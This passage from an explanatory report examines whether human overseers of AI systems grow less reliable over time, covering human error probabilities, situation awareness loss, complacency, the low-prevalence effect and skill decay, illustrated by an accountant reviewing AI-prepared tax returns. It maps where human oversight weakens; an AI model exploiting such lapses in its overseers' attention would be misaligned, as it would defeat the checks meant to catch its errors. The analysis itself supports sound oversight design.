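# Does human oversight of AI become less reliable over time? Loss of situation awareness and skill decay among overseers

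## What is an overseer's error probability, and why might it change with time?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors its work, reviews it, or takes over when it goes wrong. Suppose an accountant used to prepare company tax returns, but a year ago her firm bought an AI system to prepare them, and since then she has read and approved each one. Nearly all of the hundreds she has read were fine. Today's return puts a large overseas payment in the wrong category, which would bring the client a heavy penalty, but it looks as tidy as the others, and nobody else will check it before it goes out. Or suppose the system is down and a return is due tonight, so she has to prepare it herself for the first time in a year.

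The chance that she fails is her human error probability. A firm that relies on her needs to know that chance and whether it has changed since her first week as a reviewer. Such reliance is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems across 26 domains, 74 percent of which rely primarily on human evaluation.

### How analysts put a number on human failure

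Engineers have estimated such chances for decades, in a field called human reliability analysis. It began in the 1950s at Sandia National Laboratories, where researchers studied human error in aircraft weapons systems, and moved into nuclear power in the 1970s, according to Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's 2013 glossary of risk terms defines the field as a structured way to find where people might fail and to estimate, from data, models or expert judgment, how probable each failure is.

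The human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task when required to do it. "Overseeing the AI" is too vague to have a probability, but an analyst can count how often a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each return misses one miscategorised payment in an otherwise correct return. Preparing a return from scratch is a different task with its own probability. The chance of failing at it may rise while the chance of missing an error stays flat, or the other way round.

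The NRC glossary separates errors of omission, where a person does not do something the task requires, from errors of commission, where the person does it wrongly or does something uncalled for. The accountant makes an error of omission if she lets the bad return through, and an error of commission if she "corrects" an entry that the AI had right. Both hurt the client, but people usually use "an overseer's error probability" to mean the chance that the overseer misses an error.

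Kelly and Boring estimate that people ordinarily fail once in 100 to 1,000 attempts. The rate falls to one in 10,000 to 100,000 when they perform exceptionally well, and ranges from one in ten to every attempt when they perform poorly. They add that people are much less reliable than hardware, and that regulators are tempted to push the figures lower than is realistic. Kelly and Boring were teaching nuclear analysts, so the ordinary range may not apply to spotting a rare mistake in a well-presented AI document.

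The same person fails more often in some conditions than in others. Analysts call these conditions performance shaping factors. Kelly and Boring divide them into internal factors, which the person brings to the job (skills, abilities, attitudes), and external factors, which belong to the situation, the task or the equipment. Time available is a common external factor, since a person with more time to act is less likely to fail. It is easily confused with the time since the person last practised, which is what should worry the accountant's firm.

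Many methods treat each factor as a multiplier on a baseline:

$$P = P_0 \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$$

Here $P_0$ is the error probability under ordinary conditions, and each $m$ belongs to one performance shaping factor. It is above 1 if the condition makes failure likelier, below 1 if the condition helps, and exactly 1 if it makes no difference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the accountant's baseline chance of missing a serious error is 0.01. She is rushed, which triples it. The AI's return shows totals but not the working behind them, which doubles it again. She has a good checklist, which halves it. The result is 0.01 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or three misses in a hundred serious errors. (The plain product breaks down at the top end. A baseline of 0.2 with two multipliers of 3 gives 1.8, which is not a probability, so analysts need a cap or a correction there.)

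Analysts usually give a range around the estimate too. In Kelly and Boring's example, the middle estimate is 0.001 and the "error factor" is 5, so the plausible range runs from 0.0002 (0.001 divided by 5) to 0.005 (0.001 times 5).

The multipliers in the formula can change over time. If skill is one of them, and the accountant is less skilled in December than she was in January, her real error probability has gone up even though the number in the firm's spreadsheet hasn't changed.

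### Where the number goes in a risk model

In human reliability analysis, a reviewer is a form of recovery, meaning something that corrects the failure of another action before it does damage. Kelly and Boring's examples of recovery include a second checker, alarms and automatic safety systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, similarly treats oversight as a safety layer within a larger system of risk management.

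Risk analysts often draw such layers as an event tree, a diagram that starts from some event and branches at each safeguard on whether it works. The NRC glossary uses the example of a parachute jump. The tree branches first on whether the main parachute opens and, if it fails, on whether the reserve opens. The jumper dies only if both fail.

For the accountant's firm, the AI's mistake takes the place of the main parachute's failure, and her missed catch takes the place of the reserve's. Harm needs both, so the probabilities multiply:

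$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{AI error}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{AI error})$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the chance that she misses an error when there is one to catch. Suppose the firm files 100,000 returns a year and the AI makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000, which gives 100 bad returns. If she and her colleagues miss one in ten of them, 10 clients are harmed. If their miss rate rises to three in ten, 30 are harmed. If the vendor halves the AI's error rate in the meantime, there are only 50 bad returns, but 15 get through, which is still more than the original 10. Risk can therefore rise even as the AI improves, if its overseers become less reliable.

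The "given" matters because a person's general error rate may not hold under the condition it specifies. In a worked example by Kelly and Boring, operators at a nuclear plant have to isolate one system from another, and one of the three ways to fail is to leave two valves open. They put the chance of failing on one valve at 0.01 and on the other at 0.5, for a product of 0.005. Had they used 0.01 for both, the product would have been 0.0001, fifty times smaller. We would expect the second figure to be high if whatever kept the operator from closing one valve also kept him from closing the other. Similarly, an AI system's errors may be just the ones that look right to a human reader, in which case the accountant's record on ordinary typing mistakes would be a poor guide to her chance of catching them.

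The parachute comparison fails in one respect, because a person may check less carefully after a thousand good returns, while a reserve parachute is no less likely to open after the main one has worked a thousand times. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models people who spend less time checking as they come to believe that the AI errs less. It predicts that, when a worker's beliefs about the AI are accurate, a better AI does not reduce the rate of errors that get through, as long as the AI is still bad enough to be worth checking.

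Suppose every extra minute of checking catches a fixed fraction of the remaining errors, so that an error survives $s$ minutes of checking with probability $e^{-\alpha s}$. The AI errs at rate $q$, a missed error costs $L$, and a minute of the overseer's time costs $c$. It makes sense for her to stop checking when another minute would cost as much as it saves, which is when $\alpha L q e^{-\alpha s} = c$. Errors then get through at rate $q e^{-\alpha s} = c / (\alpha L)$, which does not depend on $q$. When the AI becomes more accurate, she checks for less time, and the rate of errors that get through stays the same. This result depends on the assumed detection curve, and *Counting the Bandages* reports that it fails under other curves. More generally, though, an analyst who lowers the AI's error rate in a risk model without changing the overseer's miss rate may be counting an improvement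 that never reaches the client.

### What can move the probability

Machines often have many failures when new, few in midlife, and more again as parts wear out. Kelly and Boring conclude that human reliability does not follow this curve. People are complex and changeable, and their reliability varies even within a day, as they start sluggish and end tired. Elapsed time alone therefore does not show how an overseer's error probability has changed. At least four things can change it, and they act at very different speeds.

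Of these causes, loss of situation awareness acts fastest. The psychologist Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1995 as perceiving what is happening around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A person who no longer actively controls a process tends to have less of it and to be less ready to take over, and researchers describe that person as out of the loop. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, reserve the phrase for drivers who are not monitoring the road. They describe a driver who has given up the controls but still watches attentively as "on the loop", and treat these states as points on a continuum. The broader sense is more useful for someone who approves AI output, because it is usually unclear how closely she is following.

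When the system goes down at four in the afternoon, the accountant does not know which figures it had already pulled in or which questions are still open with the client. She can lose track of a case like this in minutes or hours, however well she knows tax law. Here, she can catch up by spending an hour with the file.

Skill decay is slower, and catching up does not reverse it. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) describes it as the loss of trained skills or knowledge over long periods without use. Researchers call the length of such a period the retention interval. A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), treats this interval as a continuous quantity, since a person's skill may be quite different after one month without use than after twelve. The accountant can read the whole file and still fumble a calculation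 that she once did without thinking. Practice, which trainers call a refresher, restores the skill.

Medical writers tend to say "deskilling", which covers somewhat more than skill decay through disuse. The physician Samir Grover, discussing a fall in doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths after AI came into colonoscopy, reports a suggestion that doctors had changed how they search the screen because they expected the system to mark anything suspicious. That would be a new habit, which may not change over time in the same way as a forgotten skill. Either kind of loss is hard to see while the AI is running. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) calls the deskilling risk of AI assistance slow and largely invisible, based on sorting 8,356 risk scenarios, not on testing workers. The direct way to detect a loss is to measure unaided performance, which is how well the person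 does the task with the AI switched off.

Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol, in *The Lancet* (2025), use "never-skilling" for a failure to become competent in the first place, because the AI did the work during the years when the person would have learned it. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares it to learning to drive with the autopilot constantly on. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) uses the term "upskilling inhibition" and warns of a generation of clinicians less prepared to work without AI.

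In a risk model, never-skilling matters because it can raise a team's error rate through staff turnover, even if no individual gets worse. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that ten reviewers who all once did the work by hand each miss 5 percent of serious errors. Each year two of them leave, and the firm replaces them with people who have only ever worked alongside the AI and who miss 20 percent. The team's average miss rate rises from 5 percent to 11 percent after two years and 20 percent after five. A refresher does not help the newcomers, because they never learned the skill. They need the training that their predecessors got from doing the work by hand.

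Never-skilling may affect veterans as well as trainees. *AI In Dental Education*, following an article in *Nature Medicine*, roughly limits never-skilling to trainees and deskilling to veterans, but *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may have little or none with a particular kind of case. Similarly, the accountant may have years of experience with domestic returns but never have learned to handle overseas payments properly, and may now never learn.

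Learning how the AI fails lowers the accountant's error probability over the same months in which skill decay raises it. After a few hundred returns, she may know that the system is weak on overseas payments and look there first. Merat and colleagues note that operators with substantial experience and a well-developed mental model, an internal picture of how the system behaves, detect disturbances faster than operators without one. But the accountant has to find out about the errors to learn from them. If she approves a mistake and never hears of it again, she learns nothing, or learns that such returns are fine. Berzin and Topol call the adoption of an AI's errors or biases mis-skilling.

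What she learns can also go stale, because the AI changes too. The vendor ships an update that fixes the errors in overseas payments but introduces one in depreciation. Her habit of going straight to the overseas section, which used to help, now directs her attention to the wrong place. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether she has an effective way to intervene. An update can change how detectable the errors are overnight without changing how capable she is, so it does not restore the skills she has lost.

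### One value or a changing one

A risk model could give the accountant one error probability for the whole deployment, say 0.1 from the first day to the last. Or the probability could depend on how long the deployment has run and how recently she has practised, perhaps with a jump at each update. Some current work does not raise this choice. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of when to hand a project to an AI and when to take it back, compares a "costly but reliable human controller" with a cheaper AI one. It models change over time only in the AI's incidents, each of which makes further incidents more likely.

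If decay outpaces learning, an overseer's error probability rises over time. This drift can affect every reviewer in the firm at once, so it does not average out across them. It differs from the error band around an estimate, which reflects the analyst's uncertainty about a true value that may lie on either side. A single value is still simpler to use, and learning may offset some of the decay. Human error probabilities are also so uncertain that a modest drift could fall within the error band. With a middle estimate of 0.1 and an error factor of 5, the band runs from 0.02 to 0.5, so it would still contain the error probability of an overseer who went from 0.1 to 0.2.

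The NRC glossary describes two kinds of nuclear risk model that account for change over time. Analysts update a "living" model as the plant changes, so that it matches how people actually run the plant. A "dynamic" model includes time-dependent effects in the computer model itself, so that it follows an accident as it unfolds. Loss of situation awareness happens within a single shift, so capturing it would require something like a dynamic model. Skill decay and staff turnover are slow enough for a living model, in which analysts re-estimate the overseers' error probability every few months, provided that someone is also measuring how the overseers perform.

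## Why do people who only monitor a system lose track of it?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that watching a machine is often harder than doing its job. She was writing about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators watched the displays in case something went wrong. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks they could not automate. In practice, operators have to notice when the machine goes wrong and then take over from it.

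Taking over is harder than ordinary control because it usually happens when the process is already in an unusual state. The operator needs more skill than normal but is out of practice and doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge pointed out that working operators know the results of their earlier predictions and decisions as well as the current readings. They use those results in their next predictions and decisions, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from an automatic controller in a hurry doesn't have that time.

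The operator also has trouble noticing failures. The company installed the controller because it does the job better than he does, and he cannot redo its calculations as fast as it makes them. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. An accountant who approves AI-prepared tax returns is in much the same position. If she reworked every figure, the firm would save nothing by using the AI, so she checks whether each return looks plausible.

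Bainbridge's paper is a short argument and reports no experiment of her own. She suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

### An expert system that stopped working

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested the awareness part of this argument. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions in place of a human specialist, and varied how much control the operators kept. Then the expert system failed, and the operators had to decide for themselves.

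Operators with low situation awareness took longer to reach decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. An experiment like this leaves little time for skills to fade, so the delay is better evidence of lost awareness than of skill decay. The delay is a fairly mild harm and may not matter in an office, though it could be fatal in a cockpit.

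Endsley and Kiris considered three reasons people might lose track of a system they only monitor: they stop paying attention, they process information passively, or automation changes the feedback they get. The researchers concluded that passive processing was most likely responsible in their experiment. The other two can still contribute in other settings, and the effects of the three change differently over time.

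### How awareness slips away

One reason is that people's attention fades when they watch something that rarely changes. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Having operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer who gets a new document every ten minutes has more to hold her attention than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to her. But if almost every document is fine, she is still looking for something that rarely appears.

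People can also lose track of a system through complacency, even when they are well rested. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) traces vigilance failures to prolonged monitoring, and complacency to confidence in a machine that has proved highly reliable. It gives the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew relied on an automatic system to warn them of such a mistake and had not checked by hand, but the system failed.

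Loss of vigilance and complacency have different effects on whether overseers' error probability changes over the years. A break or a night's sleep should restore vigilance, so it rises and falls within each shift. Complacency depends on the machine's record. Bainbridge thought that operators would not monitor a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time, so complacency could grow with each trouble-free month.

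Passive processing can happen even when a person is paying attention. When the accountant prepared returns herself, deciding how to treat an overseas payment meant finding the contract, working out what the payment was for, comparing the possible categories and thinking about how each would affect the rest of the return. By the end she knew the client's affairs without trying to memorise them, because each step needed the result of the one before.

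Now she reads a return in which the AI has already chosen the category. She can follow every line and agree with it without comparing the alternatives. If someone asks her a week later why the payment is in that category, she may not know, even though she approved it. Memory researchers have found a similar pattern, called the generation effect, with simpler material. People remember what they generated themselves better than what they only read.

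The third reason is that people who only monitor a system get less feedback. Someone doing a job by hand learns a lot from what goes wrong. The accountant used to find out that a client's records were a mess when the totals didn't match. If the AI reconciles the totals without telling her, she no longer gets that signal, even though the records are just as messy.

An automatic system can hide a failure by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot corrected for the loss with the rudder, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it, seconds before it would have hit the sea. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure like this. She thought automatic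 systems should fail obviously, although people usually consider gradual failure a strength in human workers. An AI that fills a gap in the records with a plausible guess fails gradually in her sense, and nothing in its output alerts the reviewer to the gap.

### Leaving part of the job to the person

If people lose track because they have nothing to decide, a designer could leave them some of the deciding. Kaber and Endsley tried to find out which part. They split a task into four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) and gave each function to the person, the computer or both. This produced ten levels of automation, five of which show the range:

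| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

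Thirty university students then worked on a simulated task. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. There were too many to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times at random moments and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student about the state of the task, what it meant and what would happen next.

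While the automation worked, students did best when the computer only helped carry out their choices. When it cut out, the slowest to recover were those who had been queuing targets for the computer, as in levels 3 and 8. They also dealt with fewer targets once they were back in manual control. Kaber and Endsley thought these students had been concentrating on future targets and had lost track of the current situation. So performance after a failure did not simply get worse as the level of automation rose, and full automation was not the worst case. Someone who gives an AI agent a morning's worth of jobs and turns to planning the afternoon may be less able to step in than someone who watches it do one job at a time.

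Surprisingly, students understood what was going on better when the computer made the selection or shared in it. Their awareness did not differ in other ways. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which appears to be the full account of the same experiment, reports that these students also had a lower workload. Kaber and Endsley attributed the better understanding to people having more time to look around when they have less to do.

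This seems to contradict the 1995 study, in which people understood less when they had handed over the decisions. Part of the reason may be that these students had nothing else to do with the time they saved. The advantage tends to disappear when an experiment adds a second task that competes for attention, and a firm that buys an AI to save its reviewers' time will generally give them other work. Good understanding also did not guarantee a quick take-over, since students working at level 8 answered questions about the situation well but were still among the slowest to recover.

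### Does more automation always cost more when it fails?

Experiments with thirty students are too small to settle this question, so researchers have pooled them. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, led by Onnasch. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more of a given stage of the work or also takes on later stages. In medicine, for example, a machine could draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the treatment through a pump. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that a higher degree of automation helps more while the machine works and hurts more when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder.

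The original studies rarely reported effect sizes, so the analysts worked with rankings. Within each study, they ranked the automated systems by degree of automation and ranked the results, counting two results as different only if the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a better result and −1 if every step up goes with a worse one. The average across studies was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after people had to go back to doing the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness.

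The studies behind these averages disagree a lot. Of the eleven that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell as automation increased (including Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, at −0.84), four found no change, and two found that it rose. The pattern was much stronger in the six studies that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose what to do, where the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. However, the −0.90 seems to rest on just two experiments, because the other four studies didn't measure performance after a failure. The step from analysing to choosing is still a plausible threshold, because a person who no longer chooses the action loses the main reason to think the situation through. An AI that prepares a complete return for approval is well past that threshold.

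Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that any of this applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they noted that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. Two of the four involved military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. None of the four had found a loss of situation awareness or worse performance after a failure, though not all of them had measured these. Jamieson and Skraaning thought that designers could learn about simple work from students who learn a laboratory task in a few hours, but very little about complex systems. Their scepticism also drew on simulator studies of automation going back to 1997, which they listed in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

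Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effects of automation in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, where licensed operating crews followed realistic procedures with varying amounts of computer help. They reported that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they found no effect on workload or on how well crews performed when something failed.

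Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a fair test. In the study, a valve in the plant failed while the automation, a computerised system that helped crews work through procedures, kept working. Such a tool could easily make people better at dealing with faults as long as it works. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which was based on asking operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also had no measure of normal performance, so it could not show a trade-off between normal and failure performance even if there was one. It included only eight crews, and their own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

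Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and did not soften their conclusion. Some of the criticisms are reasonable. With eight crews, an experiment could miss a real difference in how they handled a failure. Every scenario also involved a valve that stayed open, so after the first one the crews could probably guess what to look for. The objection that the wrong thing failed is less convincing in general, because automation often runs into trouble when something outside it breaks. For example, tax software can work as designed and still produce a wrong return because a client supplied a false invoice.

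The nuclear study is some evidence that experienced people with good automated support can still spot problems in the process that the automation handles. It is almost no evidence on whether they can spot the automation's own errors, which reviewers of AI output are mainly there to catch. The laboratory studies come closer to that case, but nearly all their participants were novices at the task. It would therefore be rash to conclude from one small study of a different problem that professional reviewers lose no awareness, and equally rash to estimate the size of their loss from studies of students.

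### When the machine rarely fails

A system's degree of automation and its reliability can both change after it is deployed, and AI vendors work hard to improve reliability. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators lose situation awareness as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, and become less likely to be able to take over when they need to.

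A related problem occurs in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This could be because someone who almost never finds anything learns to stop looking sooner and wants stronger evidence before reporting a problem. Both habits can develop without fatigue or too much trust. The effect was found in image searches, and how large it would be for someone reading tax returns is unknown.

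The effect could make a risk model underestimate harm. Suppose the accountant misses 10 percent of the AI's serious mistakes, and the vendor then makes such mistakes ten times rarer. A model that keeps her miss rate at 10 percent predicts that a tenth as many bad returns will get through as before. If the rarity of mistakes raises her miss rate to 30 percent, three tenths as many will get through. The clients are still much better off than before, but three times as many are harmed as the model predicted.

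More generally, let $m$ be the overseer's miss rate before the improvement and $m'$ her miss rate after it, and suppose that the AI's error rate falls by a factor of $k$. The number of errors that get through then changes by a factor of

$$\frac{m'}{k\,m}$$

Suppose an AI improves so that it makes $1/k$ as many errors, while its overseer's miss rate rises from $m$ to $m'$. The improvement is wiped out only if $m'$ reaches $k$ times $m$, which is impossible when $m$ is above $1/k$, because a miss rate can't exceed 1. For example, if the AI improves tenfold and an overseer who used to miss 20 percent of errors stops looking altogether, half as many errors get through as before. If the overseer used to miss only 5 percent, twice as many get through, and the improvement is gone once the miss rate reaches 50 percent. Inattention can therefore undo more of the improvement when the overseer was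 better to begin with.

In the checking model from *Counting the Bandages*, people deliberately spend less time checking as errors become rarer, and the two changes cancel exactly. It is rational for them to save effort this way, whereas the low-prevalence effect could occur even in someone who is paid to take all the time she needs. In a real firm, it would be hard to separate these two effects from each other or from complacency, so an analyst who added a separate penalty for each would probably count some misses more than once.

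### How long it takes to catch up

Drivers of partly automated cars have little time to regain awareness. Martens, Stanton and their co-authors (2014) reviewed studies of adaptive cruise control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and of highly automated driving, which needs much less from the driver. With both systems, drivers who did something else at the same time had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. The main difference is that a driver using adaptive cruise control still has to attend to the road, while a driver in a highly automated car can, "for better or worse", turn to other things.

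It is less clear whether people use that freedom under partial automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier literature as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. Some found that mental workload was at a level unsuited to driving, while others found it was about the same as in manual driving.

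The time a person needs to take over varies, because she has several things to recover and may not recover them all at once. A driver can have her hands on the wheel before she sees a cyclist, and can see the cyclist before she works out where he is heading. People with poorer situation awareness when the automation fails also tend to take longer to regain control, so two drivers with the same skill and the same warning can have very different chances of reacting in time.

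Even experienced professionals can regain awareness of one part of a situation and miss another. Endsley's *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* examines the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew meant to fly to a nearby beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R, so they entered R into the flight computer. The computer's database used R for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane banked away from its route. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes trying to understand what had happened. They turned back towards the right course, but the plane had been descending the whole time, and Endsley found no sign that they knew how close the ground was.

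What counts for the overseer's error probability is how the time she needs compares with the time she has. Leaving aside other ways to fail,

$$P(\text{fails to take over in time}) = P(T_{\text{needed}} > T_{\text{available}})$$

An overseer who has lost track of a system needs longer to step in, and the task determines how much time is available. Bainbridge sorted processes roughly by this available time. If a fault takes several minutes to do harm, an operator can work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. With somewhat less time, the operator may still be able to act quickly enough by using responses practised until they are automatic, but maintaining them takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. If a fault can do its damage within seconds, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automated response would do, and that nobody should build the process if engineers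 could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

An accountant who has to finish a return by midnight has hours, and one hour with the file will restore most of her lost understanding of it. A person supervising an AI agent that can send payments on its own may have to regain that understanding before the next payment clears.

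## How fast do unused skills fade, and which fade first?

Spending an hour with the file does not restore a decayed skill. To measure skill decay, researchers train people until they can do a task, test them, and test them again after a period away from the task, called the retention interval. Retention is performance on the later test compared with performance at the end of training.

Because studies score performance in different units, meta-analysts convert the difference into standard deviations:

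$$d = \frac{M_{\text{later}} - M_{\text{end}}}{SD}$$

Here $M_{\text{end}}$ is the group's average score at the end of training, $M_{\text{later}}$ is its average after the retention interval, and $SD$ is the standard deviation of individual scores. If trainees average 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, and 72 points three months later, then $d$ is −0.8.

Researchers can also measure how much practice people need to get back to their old level. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes a 1906 experiment in which a researcher named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. In early experiments like this one, people did badly on their first attempts but relearned faster than they had originally learned. The accountant's first attempt matters most if she has to finish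 a return tonight, but how fast she relearns matters more if she has two weeks.

### Two forgetting curves

Researchers usually describe forgetting with one of two curves. The exponential curve is

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

and the power law is

$$R = (1 + bt)^{-c}$$

In both curves, $R$ is the fraction of the original performance that remains and $t$ is the time since the last practice. In the exponential curve, $S$ is the skill's stability, the time it takes for $R$ to fall to about 37 percent. In the power law, $b$ sets how soon forgetting gets going, and $c$ sets how steep it is in the long run.

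Suppose that the accountant keeps 80 percent of her skill after one month. The exponential curve then needs an $S$ of about 4.5 months. The power law fits equally well with $b = 1$ per month and $c = 0.32$. The two curves agree at one month and then separate:

| Months without practice | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 64% |
| 6 | 26% | 53% |
| 12 | 7% | 44% |
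| 24 | 0.5% | 35% |

On the exponential curve, she loses a fifth of what remains every month. On the power law, she also loses a fifth in the first month, but only about 2 percent of what remains in the month after her first year. A study lasting only a few weeks can hardly distinguish the two curves, but after a year she would have forgotten nearly everything on the exponential curve and would still have almost half on the power law.

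NASA's training researchers favour the power law. *Risk of Performance Errors Due to Training Deficiencies* (Barshi) uses a version of it to describe how people respond more slowly as the time since training grows. *Effects of Long-Duration Space Flight on Training Retention and Transfer* (Barshi, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which forgetting of facts was fast at first and then levelled off. In a study of memory for television programmes, it levelled off after about eight years.

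However, a power law that fits a group may not describe anyone in it. If each person forgets exponentially, but some much faster than others, the group's average can follow a power law. It does so exactly if the individual forgetting rates have a gamma distribution. The 44 percent left after a year could then be an average of reviewers who have kept nearly everything and reviewers who have lost nearly everything, and a firm would want to know which of its reviewers are in each group.

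### What the pooled studies found

In 1998, Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles. People tested straight after training had lost almost no skill ($d = -0.01$), while people tested after more than a year had lost 1.4 standard deviations. A loss that size would put the average person at about the 8th percentile of the newly trained.

Skill loss is uneven between these two points. About half of the results came from intervals of a week or less, and only 2 percent from intervals of more than a year. Tatel repeated the analysis with studies published up to 1998, keeping only tasks that involve physical movement. The table gives both sets of effect sizes, as Tatel reports them, with the number of results in brackets. Tatel's column covers only measures of accuracy.

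| Retention interval | Arthur and colleagues | Tatel, physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 0.02 (3) | counted in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

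(Tatel's table puts the loss after a year at −1.27, slightly smaller than the −1.4 that Arthur and colleagues give in their abstract.)

Where there is plenty of data, the two sets of results differ most in the first week. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of one standard deviation, while Tatel found hardly any. This may be partly because Arthur's older collection included tasks with little physical movement, such as memorising nonsense syllables, detecting letters and searching a display. Arthur and colleagues found that people lose cognitive skills more readily than physical ones. Tatel could not test this because the newer collection leaves out purely cognitive tasks.

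The 1998 analysis is closer to the accountant's work because checking tax returns is a cognitive task, but most of its evidence covers days or weeks. The newer analysis, which concerns skills like suturing and juggling, has better evidence on longer intervals.

A third meta-analysis, by Wang and colleagues in 2013, covered only training relevant to workplaces. Tatel reports that it found a loss of 0.71 standard deviations at three to six months, about half the 1998 figure for the same interval. It had no results beyond six months.

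The published version of Tatel's work, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. On average, people lost 0.08 standard deviations per month on measures of accuracy, and 0.06 on measures of speed or of speed and accuracy combined. They lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for the combined measures. In the dissertation, Tatel estimates that someone with median accuracy in a newly trained group would fall to about the 16th percentile of that group after 9 to 12 months without much practice.

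These monthly figures come from fitting a straight line to the data, whereas both forgetting curves bend. Tatel also tried curved functions, which fitted no better for speed or the combined measures. They fitted better for accuracy, but Tatel rejected them because they implied that people would at some point improve without practice. The decline cannot stay linear forever, since people cannot lose more than they learned. Only 29 of the 493 retention intervals were longer than six months, so the data are too sparse to show what happens after a year or two.

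The length of the interval without practice explained only 14 percent of the variation between studies in accuracy and 5 percent in speed. So a firm can't judge well how much skill its accountant has lost just from knowing that she hasn't prepared a tax return for a year. The kind of task and the quality of her training also matter.

### Flying a spacecraft and following a checklist

*Degradation of Learned Skills* (Sitterley and Berge, 1972), a Boeing study for NASA, compared two kinds of skill in the same people. The researchers trained 45 Boeing engineers and scientists, most of whom had never flown anything, to steer a simulated space vehicle from launch into orbit. On each flight, which took almost seven minutes, they watched the instruments and used a control stick to keep the vehicle on a planned path.

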